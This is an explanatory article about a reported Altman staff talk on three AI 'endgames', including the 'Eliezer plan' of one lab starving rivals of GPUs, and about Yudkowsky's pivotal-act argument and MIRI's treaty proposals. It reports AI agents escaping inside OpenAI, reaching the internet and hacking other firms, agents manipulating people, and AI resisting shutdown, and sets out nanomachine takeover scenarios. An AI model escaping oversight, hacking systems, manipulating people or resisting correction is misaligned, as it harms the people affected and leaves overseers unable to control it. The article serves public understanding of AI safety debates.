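# The "Eliezer plan": Sam Altman's October 2026 scenario of one AI lab cutting off its rivals' GPUs

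## What did Altman tell OpenAI's staff about a single dominant lab?

The "Eliezer plan" is a scenario in which one artificial intelligence (AI) company is the first to build AI that improves itself, grows enormously rich as a result, and uses the money to deprive every other developer of the chips they need to compete. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described the scenario to his staff in mid-October 2026. It was the last of three ways he said the industry might develop advanced AI safely, and he called it terrible. He named it after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist who in 2022 had used the burning of all the world's AI chips as a thought experiment.

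These chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many simple calculations at once. Developers use them both to train large AI models and to run the models for customers. People in the industry often use "GPU" to mean any AI chip. They call the computing power available to a developer "compute", and it depends mainly on how many chips the developer owns or rents. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

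Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster, and so on. OpenAI is openly working toward the early stages of this. Its June 2026 plan, *built for broad benefit*, lists an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals and states its internal belief that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research alongside its human staff. That falls some way short of Altman's scenario, which requires self-improvement fast enough, and confined enough to one company, that nobody else can keep up.

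### The leak and its sources

Everything the public knows about the talk comes from one article, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, published on 19 October 2026. Its reporters, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati, cited two people with knowledge of the staff meeting, which took place the week before. The article is paywalled, and nobody has published a recording or transcript.

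Most people therefore learned of the story from other outlets, which retold it over the following two days. Long Yue's (龙玥) *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, is the closest paraphrase. Xinzhiyuan's (新智元) *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) and Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) are longer Chinese pieces that mix the reported facts with background and commentary. The Pakistani newspaper The News International published a short English version, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

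The four retellings agree on the main points. This is good evidence of what The Information printed, but it adds nothing to the evidence of what Altman said, since none of the four seems to have had its own source. It is also unclear whether the two people were at the meeting or heard about it from colleagues. The retellings differ on small details. Altman reportedly complained that the industry has too few workable ideas for a "speed limit" on AI. Xinzhiyuan places the complaint at the meeting, which it calls an all-hands, while Huxiu says he made it to staff on an earlier occasion.

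Still, the gist is probably right. The reporters had two sources and quoted particular phrases, and Altman has also publicly expressed the preferences they attribute to him.

### Why the subject came up in October

The talk followed months of security incidents involving AI models. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July. By the time of the meeting, according to Long, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all broken into or damaged computer systems, including some belonging to their own makers. OpenAI was hurrying to improve its safeguards before its next major release.

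On 29 September, AI companies had joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The Information linked Altman's talk to the administration's first system for policing the developers of "superintelligence". The News International reported that a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had just adopted its charter.

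Altman was discussing how to end the race while OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic, were competing for the same investors. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Xinzhiyuan, citing Reuters, put Anthropic's target valuation at $2 trillion. OpenAI was trying to raise about $30 billion, at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, before Anthropic could list. Anthropic filed its prospectus a week after the leak (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*), and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, expected its shares to start trading on 19 November.

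### The three options

The first option is an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would enforce safety standards on frontier model developers. Altman leaned toward this option, and he had called for something like it in a 2023 essay with his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever and again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI's Altman* (2026).

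Altman called the second option the "Demis plan", after Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. About ten years ago, Hassabis proposed an AI counterpart to CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run together. The largest labs would merge or channel their research through one shared institution, which would supply new models to participating countries. Hassabis now asks for much less. Huxiu points out that his July 2026 proposal was for a standards body modelled on the American financial industry's self-regulator, to which companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

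The third option, the "Eliezer plan", is a sequence of events more than an institution. As Long gives it, the steps are these:

1. One developer achieves RSI before anyone else does.
2. RSI brings that developer economic power.
3. The developer uses this economic power to deprive all other developers of compute. In Altman's phrase, it melts everyone else's GPUs.

Without RSI, the leader has no special source of wealth, and without that wealth it can't control anyone else's chips. At the end of the sequence, one company controls advanced AI and decides whether anyone else may work on it.

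None of the accounts has Altman explaining why the "Eliezer plan" was on a list of ways to develop AI safely, but the reasoning is presumably that a company with no rivals close behind it could slow down and check its work. The "Demis plan" would end the race too. Xinzhiyuan observes that under both plans, only one place could build the strongest AI. The companies would sign an agreement under the Demis plan, while under the Eliezer plan one company would win and the rest would have no say.

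### What Altman said about the third option

"Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman told the staff, according to The News International. The Chinese accounts appear to translate the same sentence. He said he had included the option only for completeness. As far as the reports show, he objected to the concentration of power. He wanted people to stay in control of the technology and did not want advanced AI to end up inside a single company. That objection would apply to OpenAI too, but no account reports him saying what OpenAI would do if it reached RSI first.

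The leak does not show that OpenAI plans to cut off its rivals, or that it has studied how to. Huxiu stresses that the talk was not an official strategy document. The Information's summary presents all three options as proposals "the industry has discussed", so Altman was relaying other people's ideas as well as judging them. It is not public who in the industry had discussed the third option, or in what form. The name "Eliezer plan" seems to be Altman's own, and people inside the company reportedly took it as a dig at Anthropic.

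Altman said that OpenAI would have to decide within the next year which of the paths to promote. He also said that the first two require large-scale coordination among companies or governments, and that OpenAI could not cede ground to its competitors in the meantime. Since he rejected the third path, the choice is in practice between the first two. Unlike the third, both depend on other people's consent, and he gave no date by which anyone might give it.

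None of the retellings includes a comment from OpenAI, and the company does not appear to have confirmed or disputed the report since. No second leak from the meeting has surfaced. Two later public statements support the account of Altman's preferences, but neither is about the staff meeting, so they don't confirm the details of the talk. At the end of October, Altman gave a podcast interview to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, which was published as "Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence" and highlighted by Parekh (2026) in *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future, as Anthropic Goes Public*. On 30 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such an agreement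 is much closer to the first option than to the third.

### What "melting" rivals' GPUs means

The most quoted phrase from the talk is ambiguous. Taken figuratively, it means that the winning lab uses its money to get hold of the chips, so that its rivals have nothing to train on and drop out of the market. That could look like ordinary, if ruthless, business. Taken literally, it means that the lab disables hardware its rivals already have, which would be sabotage.

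The retellings describe the last step in slightly different words, here in translation where the original is Chinese:

| Account | What the winning lab uses | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Long | the economic power gained from RSI | the lab deprives all other developers of computing resources |
| Xinzhiyuan | the economic power that comes with RSI, glossed as money | the lab cuts off the other developers' compute, so that they can never catch up |
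| Huxiu | a growing technical lead together with economic strength | the lab can stop competitors from obtaining the compute they need |
| The News International | overwhelming economic power | the lab starves rivals of hardware |

In all four accounts, the dominant lab uses economic power against its rivals. Only Huxiu adds a technical lead, in what appears to be the writer's own elaboration, and there too the result is that rivals can't get chips. None of the accounts describes a cyberattack, a physical attack or a machine that seeks out GPUs. The idea that GPUs would literally be melted comes mostly from headlines. Xinzhiyuan's headline refers to melting all the world's GPUs, but its article is the most explicit of the four that the melting is not literal. It explains that nanomachines destroy the chips in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, while Altman's version relies on money instead.

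The closest accounts therefore support the figurative reading, in which the lab spends money and its rivals lose compute as a result, but they don't support anything more exact. To "deprive" developers of compute, or to "cut it off", suggests taking away capacity they already use, while stopping them from "obtaining" it suggests buying up future supply and leaving their existing chips running. The choice of verb may be Altman's, the reporters' or the translators'. It is equally unclear whether he meant buying chips, outbidding rivals for rented capacity, or taking over the rival companies, and he may not have had any particular method in mind, since he was describing an option he had already dismissed.

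## What did Yudkowsky mean by a pivotal act and by burning all GPUs?

Yudkowsky argued that the first people to build very powerful AI would have to do more than make their own system safe, because somebody else would soon build an unsafe one. They would have to use their system for a single action large enough to stop everyone else. He called this a pivotal act, and he used the example of burning all GPUs to show roughly how large it would have to be.

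He made the argument in written conversations with other researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published them as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. He repeated the argument in a June 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason across as wide a range of subjects as people can. Yudkowsky spoke of melting GPUs in the conversations and of burning them in the essay, so Altman's phrase is closer to the earlier version.

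### A deliberately strict definition

Yudkowsky explained much of his vocabulary on Arbital, a reference site. Arbital's *Pivotal act* formally defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. The long horizon excludes good deeds that don't settle whether humanity survives AI. A cure for cancer this year, for example, would make no difference in a billion years if AI wiped out humanity next year.

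At first "pivotal" covered disasters too, so an AI that killed everyone would have counted as a pivotal event. Researchers then found they had no convenient word for actions that secure a good outcome, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal" only for good events. In this later usage, a pivotal act either settles the outcome in humanity's favour or makes a good outcome far more likely.

Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch but shouldn't. For example, a funder who fears human extinction might offer grants for AI safety, and a researcher might prefer to write about self-driving lorries putting drivers out of work because they know they can finish that paper. They could argue that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries more hostile to each other, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step is possible, but the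 paper would be only one small influence among many, whereas a pivotal act has to change the odds of extinction substantially by itself.

Arbital illustrates this with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human), red for good and black for bad. Dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that raised the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

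The site also sorts some possible events:

| Arbital's category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Potentially pivotal | making some people far more intelligent than anyone now alive; copying human minds onto computers and running them at high speed; preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising |
| Borderline | a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies; a widely used gene therapy that gives everyone an IQ of at least 120 |
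| Not significant enough | curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis; making a billion dollars on the stock market |

Mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026. The race between the labs carried on as before, as Arbital's classification implies it would.

Some of the pivotal examples involve no attack on anyone. In one, an AI copies fifty human researchers onto computers, where they think 10,000 times faster. They would have about 27 years to work on the alignment problem for each day that passed for their rivals, who would all keep their chips. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the term more narrowly, for an act that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world.

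The narrow sense has become the more common one. The forum post *"Pivotal Acts" Means Something Specific* traces the term's popularity to the publication of the 2021 conversations. Its author had first heard people discuss the idea in 2020, and thought most of them had picked up the meaning from context and never read the Arbital page.

### The argument that someone has to act

Yudkowsky did not set out his case as a formal proof, but it comes to something like this:

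1. Soon after one group becomes able to build AI that could destroy the world, several others will be able to do so too.
2. At least one of them will build it without aligning it, and the first group can't prevent this just by aligning its own system.
3. Agreements, laws and persuasion won't stop the others either.
4. The first group must therefore use its AI to stop them, while few or no others have anything comparable.
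5. Any AI weak enough to be safe whatever its goals is too weak to do this.
6. The first group must therefore align an AI that is powerful enough to kill everyone, and must succeed at the first attempt.

Most of the essay is about the last step. Yudkowsky was trying to show how hard alignment is, and he used the need for a pivotal act to explain why researchers can't avoid the hard version of the problem by building a modest system.

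His usual example of the next group was Facebook AI Research, the AI lab of the company now called Meta, whose leaders he thought were contemptuous of safety. If the leading lab built a system as safe as a sponge and declared victory, he wrote, Facebook would still destroy the world six months later, because the safe system would do nothing to stop it. The same would happen if the leading lab discovered that its own AI was plotting against it and switched it off.

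The fifth premise rules out what Yudkowsky called a "pivotal weak act". He argued that if people could already stop all dangerous AI projects, they would not need to wait for an AI to help them. If they can't, it is because the people they would have to stop are about as capable as they are, so the AI must contribute something its makers could not have worked out themselves. An AI that can do that can also do other things its makers did not ask for. He compared this to driving, since nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

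Engineers would also lack two safeguards they normally rely on. They could not practise, because other people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all GPUs, even if it did no other harm. They also could not check the AI's plan before carrying it out, because a plan that people could fully understand would not need an AI to invent it. Yudkowsky compared such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while its engineered protections keep working.

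### What burning all GPUs would involve

In the thought experiment, an AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and destroy every GPU in the world. In 2021 Yudkowsky specified that the machines should do "only" this, and most of the difficulty comes from that restriction. They would have to recognise GPUs wherever people keep them and leave everything else alone, in surroundings too varied for anyone to describe in advance. The AI would have to handle all those details as its makers wished.

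The technology is itself dangerous. Yudkowsky also uses nanomachines in *AGI Ruin* to illustrate how a hostile AI could kill everyone. In his example, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, persuades or bribes someone to mix the products, and obtains a tiny factory that builds the nanomachines. An AI that burned GPUs would have the same abilities, and its makers would have given it permission to use them.

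This is why he thought the example needlessly hard to align, and he wrote that he did not advocate it. He chose it because every act he thought might work was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas considered acceptable in public debate. If he had named one he favoured, people would have argued about whether he should have said it. If the GPU example outraged anyone, he could truthfully say that he did not want to do it.

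He also called burning all GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power required, and he points out that this is part of the disclaimer. If nothing less would do, burning all GPUs would be the smallest sufficient act and so the right one, and he could not disown it. He disowned the example but still believed that somebody would have to do something nearly as drastic. In September 2021 he told Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher and his main partner in the conversations, that he had a different act in mind, which would be easier to align but just as far outside the Overton window. He did not say what it was.

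Yudkowsky used the GPU example mainly to test other people's proposals for aligning AI. He asked whether a proposed method would work on a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. He thought many proposals failed immediately, because the method either produced a system too weak for the job or would not control one that was strong enough.

### Why a single task and not an AI that runs the world

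Yudkowsky considered it hopeless to start by building a sovereign, his term for an AI that would look after humanity permanently, even though an AI capable of a pivotal act might seem powerful enough for that role. A sovereign would pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and it would not let anyone stop it, since by design nobody would have good reason to. Its makers would have to convey all of human values correctly, without practice, and the system would never let them correct a mistake.

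An AI built for the single task of preventing the next dangerous AI needs no view on how people ought to live. Its makers could leave out every ability the task doesn't require, and in 2021 Yudkowsky expected any working solution to consist almost entirely of such omissions. He hoped, for instance, that an AI could engineer nanomachines without modelling human psychology in detail. According to Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would make the AI that performs it much safer to build. Safety is easy to achieve without usefulness, as with a rock that has "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

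The act's effect could also be temporary. In what Arbital calls the nice case, the AI prevents hostile superintelligences for a while, with acceptable collateral damage. People would then have time to work on the larger problem without a rival about to catch up.

For this to work, the AI must be corrigible, meaning it lets its makers correct it or switch it off even where its goals differ from theirs. Yudkowsky thought building such an AI was less hopeless than building a sovereign, but still beyond what researchers knew how to do. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. MIRI had looked for, but not found, a mathematical description of an agent that would accept being shut down without also trying to cause the shutdown. Yudkowsky compared the task to taking a system that has mastered arithmetic and teaching it that,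 as a special case, 222 + 222 makes 555. The system might give that answer in training, but he expected the lesson to fail on unfamiliar problems.

### How soon would others follow?

Yudkowsky's numbers are guesses based on how technology spreads. In *AGI Ruin* he expected five more groups to have the dangerous capability within two years of the first group. In 2021 he had estimated that only a few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years. He told anonymous questioners that DeepMind would probably develop AGI first and another company would follow within a year. He expected that after two years the technology would be reaching Facebook, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing the code from one another.

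This has held up well for the largest companies. The security incidents of 2026 involved models from four rival companies. They came nowhere near destroying the world, but they suggest that several developers' models gain dangerous abilities at about the same time.

Small groups are less certain to follow, because that depends on whether they can get enough chips. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving it about every 15 months. Yudkowsky accepted that governments controlling all the chips used for training could keep AGI to themselves for those seven years if, as with nuclear weapons, there were a clearly marked point at which it became deadly and nobody was tempted to push it further. He worried that a new kind of algorithm would eventually make even single GPUs dangerous, so that governments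 would have to lock those down too. The first premise therefore assumes that chips remain freely available, which governments could change.

The second premise, that a safe leader doesn't make the others safe, seems almost self-evident. One of the anonymous questioners disagreed, arguing that nobody wants an AI that will kill them, so the leader could share the benefits of its own system and remove the reason to build another. Yudkowsky replied that many developers don't expect their AI to kill anyone and would build it for profit or because it was exciting. He seems right about their motives. But the premise also assumes that one hostile AI could destroy a world already guarded by friendly AIs with a head start, and he gives much less support for this. He did argue that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate against humanity, but that argument is about unaligned AIs.

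### Could governments stop them instead?

Yudkowsky told the same group that the main obstacle was technical. He said that even if a handful of leading projects cooperated perfectly, they could not stop somebody else from building AGI a few months or years later, and neither could major governments unwilling to risk nuclear war. One questioner replied that this sounded like a large-scale coordination failure. That is a good point, because nobody would need a pivotal act if all the important governments enforced a ban. Yudkowsky called the problem technical because he had already ruled out such a ban.

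He ruled it out because he thought, as he told Ngo, that any given government would probably prepare for AGI no better than governments had prepared for the mortgage crisis of 2007 or for pandemics before 2020. He also thought the best possible cooperation was the kind the United States and the Soviet Union had managed over nuclear war, such as the direct line between their leaders, and he doubted that today's governments could repeat even that.

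Ngo thought Yudkowsky was selecting the gloomy cases. Many countries had imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity in 2020, which Yudkowsky admitted he had not foreseen. Somebody in the 1930s with Yudkowsky's outlook would have expected nuclear weapons to spread far more widely than they did. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, added that the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons included verification and had worked, while the one on biological weapons had none and had failed. Yudkowsky granted that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but said that, unlike AI, they don't pour out gold right up until they ignite the atmosphere. A country that gives up AI gives up wealth, and nobody can tell it exactly where the danger begins.

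The White House accord has since shown that governments do react once AI causes visible trouble, but it falls far short of controlling the world's chips. Yudkowsky himself now campaigns for an international treaty, which suggests he no longer thinks politics is hopeless.

### Is there really no weak pivotal act?

Ngo put forward several candidates in 2021. Each would use AI for something less drastic than an attack on hardware, and Yudkowsky rejected them all:

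| Ngo's suggestion | Yudkowsky's objection |
|---|---|
| Use AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can | The AI would have to write AI code and understand human minds in detail, which is more dangerous than designing nanomachines |
| Monitor all AGI projects closely enough for the United States and China to run a joint one | Governments would never agree to enough monitoring, and less would fail once the knowledge had spread |
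| Produce evidence of the danger strong enough to frighten world leaders into slowing down | This would take superhuman skill at manipulating people, about the worst thing to ask of an AI |

He also asked why nobody was already doing the monitoring if it was possible. Its absence now doesn't rule it out later. It may be impossible this year because leaders are not yet alarmed, and become possible once they are. Real accidents can alarm them without any superhuman manipulation.

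The dilemma behind the fifth premise also has a gap. Yudkowsky divides all acts into those that people can already do and those that need an intelligence beyond ours, but some work fits neither group because people could do it, just not in the time available. Arbital's fifty copied researchers, for example, are only faster than the originals, not cleverer, and Arbital still counts copying them as pivotal. An AI that did research at a human level, but very quickly and in great numbers, might achieve much the same. Yudkowsky would probably answer that copied humans would share our values while an AI might not, and that people would struggle to tell its honest alignment research from research meant to mislead them. This is a serious difficulty, but it is a different objection from the AI being too weak to help.

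Mathematics provides a partial test. Ngo suggested that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that his view did not rule this out, and that if proving some theorem would save the world, he would switch to that line of research at once. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, and no catastrophe followed. Ngo was right that an AI can be very powerful in one field without trying to take over the world. But nobody has found a way to stop a rival AI project by proving a theorem, which is the point Yudkowsky's argument depended on.

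The claim that no weak pivotal act exists remains plausible but unproven. It rests partly on an unsuccessful search for one by people who had only the AI of 2021 to consider. Ngo complained that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". The complaint has some merit, because the idea assumes that safety must come from one decisive act and overlooks several partial measures that might together be enough.

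### How much depends on a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky expected a short takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He told Ngo that less than five years would probably pass between the first roughly human-level AGI and one that could destroy the world if its owners gave it more computing power. He also said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars became a commercial product. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so he was wrong about the order of events, but that doesn't show that takeoff will be slow.

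The claim that nothing weaker will help depends on a fast takeoff, or something close to it. If AI stayed near human level for a decade, researchers could study it, use it for alignment research and learn from accidents that didn't kill everyone, and governments would have more warning. The claim that rivals will catch up doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, because technology spreads at any speed of progress.

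A slow takeoff would make a pivotal act less necessary, but also much harder and perhaps impossible, because the leader has to overpower everyone else while it is only months ahead of them. If AI improves quickly enough, a few months could be enough to turn a useful assistant into a system that nobody can resist. But if progress is gradual, the second-placed lab will have an AI almost as good, which could detect the nanomachines or defend against them.

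Only the third premise depends directly on politics failing, but the argument needs that premise. Effective worldwide control of AI chips, begun early enough, would make a pivotal act unnecessary even if takeoff were fast.

### What odds he gave it

Yudkowsky set a very low standard for success. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he would accept an AGI that performed its pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in building an AGI that wasn't almost certain to kill everyone, and that anyone who managed that could probably get the chance below 5% with slightly more effort.

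Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to manage it. In 2021 he used "miracle" to mean any development that would prove his picture of the problem wrong in a helpful way. Ngo asked whether the chance that such a miracle would save humanity was above or below 10%, and Yudkowsky said below. He would not give an exact figure, but added that much of his pessimism came from how unprepared people were to use a miracle if one occurred.

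Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible in principle. He wrote that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In his view, they lacked time and the chance to fail and try again. According to MIRI's summary of his practical advice in 2021, he wanted researchers to become able to run large alignment experiments in secret, to publish less in general, and to find more exceptional people who might have new ideas.

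## Does Yudkowsky's name fit the scenario Altman described?

The name fits only partly. In both Altman's scenario and Yudkowsky's idea, whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI uses it to stop everyone else, without their consent, by taking away their chips. Almost everything else is different, including the reason for doing it.

| | Yudkowsky's GPU example | Altman's "Eliezer plan" |
|---|---|---|
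| Who acts | the first group able to build AI that could destroy the world | the first company to achieve RSI |
| Means | nanomachines that the AI designs | money that the company earns through RSI |
| Purpose | to stop an unaligned AI from killing everyone | not reported; perhaps safety, perhaps just winning |
| What the actor must solve first | aligning an AI for one narrow but very dangerous task | RSI; alignment does not come up |
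| The actor's own chips | burn with the rest | keep running |
| How long it lasts | perhaps only until people solve the larger problem | indefinitely, it seems |
| Does its author endorse it? | no, though he thought something nearly as drastic was necessary | no, he called it terrible |

The two scenarios differ in what happens to the winner's own chips. In the phrase that The Information used as its headline, the firm melts "everyone else's" GPUs, while Yudkowsky wrote about burning all of them. Taken literally, his example leaves nobody with the hardware for large models, and the group responsible wrecks its own business along with its rivals', which no company would do for profit. In Altman's version, the winner ends up with the only large supply of something everyone wants, so it could follow all three steps without believing that AI was dangerous.

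Safety is presumably part of the purpose, but nothing in the reported steps obliges the winner to slow down once it has won.

The other large gap is alignment, which was most of Yudkowsky's argument but is missing from the reported steps. He would expect the company's AI to kill everyone between the first step and the second. His institute considered a much better supervised monopoly in MIRI (2025), with a single project under tight international controls and all other development banned, and concluded that by far the most likely outcome was still that "we all die". Altman objected to the power one company would have, while Yudkowsky would object that the AI would hold that power instead of the company.

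The form of the name adds to the confusion. Hassabis did propose the "Demis plan", or something like it, so a listener would naturally assume that Yudkowsky had proposed the "Eliezer plan". Readers of the leak had little to correct that assumption. Long and The News International say only that Yudkowsky is an AI safety theorist, but Xinzhiyuan explains that he never advocated burning GPUs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described something closer to Altman's third option in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, the leading AI project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world completely, and use it to suppress its competitors. Still, Altman had some reason to choose Yudkowsky's name, because Yudkowsky made melting GPUs a stock example among AI safety researchers.

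### What Yudkowsky proposes now

Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop everyone, including whichever lab is ahead. He had lost hope in the technical route before he published the GPU example in *AGI Ruin*. On 1 April 2022, he announced a new MIRI strategy of "death with dignity", as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. It was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but he wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. If he is right, no lab can carry out a pivotal act without killing everyone, and the remaining hope is that nobody builds the AI.

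He made this case in TIME magazine in March 2023. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down all large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

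Yudkowsky's article proposing airstrikes is the closest he has come to advocating the destruction of other people's GPUs, and it caused an outcry. The airstrikes would be acts of war by states enforcing an agreement, which is very different from a company buying up the supply. But anyone who remembers him mainly for that article might well think of him when people talk about melting chips.

By 2025 Yudkowsky was less fatalistic, at least in public. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a position paper he and Soares co-wrote with others, argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. In September of that year, he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "anyone" includes careful and well-meaning developers. They suggested a very low limit on unmonitored hardware, about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, and wanted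 to outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI methods.

### The draft treaty

Two months later MIRI's governance researchers set out what an agreement might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Since neither trusts the other, much of the text is about verification. The main rules are these:

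- Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023) must keep it in a registered facility that inspectors can monitor.
- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers may train under supervision.
- Inspectors watch chip production, so that they know where new chips go.
- Research that brings superintelligence closer, or makes the agreement harder to verify, is illegal.

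The first two rules work together, because somebody with a cluster just small enough to escape registration could break them only very slowly. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed, which is typical for training, would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. The upper limit is also strict by industry standards. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, which is 20 times the limit.

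Better algorithms would undermine all this, which is the reason for restricting research. If efficiency improved at the rate in the OpenAI estimate that Ngo cited in 2021, 16 chips could do the work of about 700 after seven years. The research restriction is probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can find a data centre by its electricity use but would struggle to detect a new training idea sent by email.

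The draft is less strict about existing hardware than the TIME article was. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the current AI applications that are safe, so companies could keep running them on monitored chips but could not train much stronger ones. This is still compute denial, because it would deny labs the compute to race toward stronger AI, and it would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind equally. It includes the leader because of the premise in MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement that if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe.

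MIRI's researchers also compared several possible responses to advanced AI, including a national project in which the United States would race ahead and take unilateral control of AI development worldwide. That is roughly Altman's third option, with a government in place of the company. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a global halt was the only one of these responses without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophic harm.

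In the conference version of the treaty paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today. They admit that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. They propose the agreement as an end goal that governments could approach in stages.

MIRI is more hopeful about China than many American politicians are. In a memo updated on 13 October 2026, it collected official statements to show that China has signalled willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. The statements are useful evidence against the claim that talks would be pointless, but a government can be sincerely willing to talk and still refuse to let foreign inspectors count its chips.

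Yudkowsky and Soares were still campaigning when Altman gave his talk. In the anniversary post a month earlier, Yudkowsky and colleagues offered 1,000 free copies of the book and wrote that they needed "all hands on deck". They noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress in January.

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI do not appear to have replied to Altman's label. By early December MIRI had posted a memo on why people may be unable to unplug a rogue AI agent and a piece on the growing calls from AI company heads and employees for a slowdown, but nothing on the "Eliezer plan". Yudkowsky does much of his arguing on X, where a short reply could easily have gone unreported.

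### Was the name a dig at Anthropic?

According to Long, some OpenAI employees took the name as veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to core people there. Xinzhiyuan attributes the claim to one person with knowledge of the matter, who said people inside the company saw it that way. The two versions are compatible if a single source described how several colleagues had reacted. Long's word for the source, 知情人士, can be singular or plural, so it doesn't show how many sources Long had. The summary above Long's article says Altman himself hinted at a link between the plan and Anthropic, but the article supports only the employees' interpretation.

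Neither outlet explains what the ties are. Several are public, and some go back a long way:

- In October 2013 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive and then a biophysicist at Stanford, met Yudkowsky and others to discuss MIRI's strategy. MIRI published a record of the conversation.
- Holden Karnofsky, who was also at that meeting, later ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave MIRI millions of dollars. He joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.
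- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to MIRI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.
- Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI before he became a safety researcher at Anthropic.

Few people worried early about AI, and most of them knew one another, but that is weak grounds for attributing Anthropic's strategy to Yudkowsky, who wants the company's frontier research shut down. He told the New York Times in September 2025 that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest of the industry and that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better. He said this made no difference and that the law should treat all the companies the same. In his view, Anthropic's policy of staying at the frontier to make AI safer just adds another company to the race.

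The anniversary post is no less critical of Anthropic. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that the company "stumbled upon" hacking ability comparable to a nation state's when it developed its Mythos model. They also mention an incident in which Anthropic's agents manipulated people.

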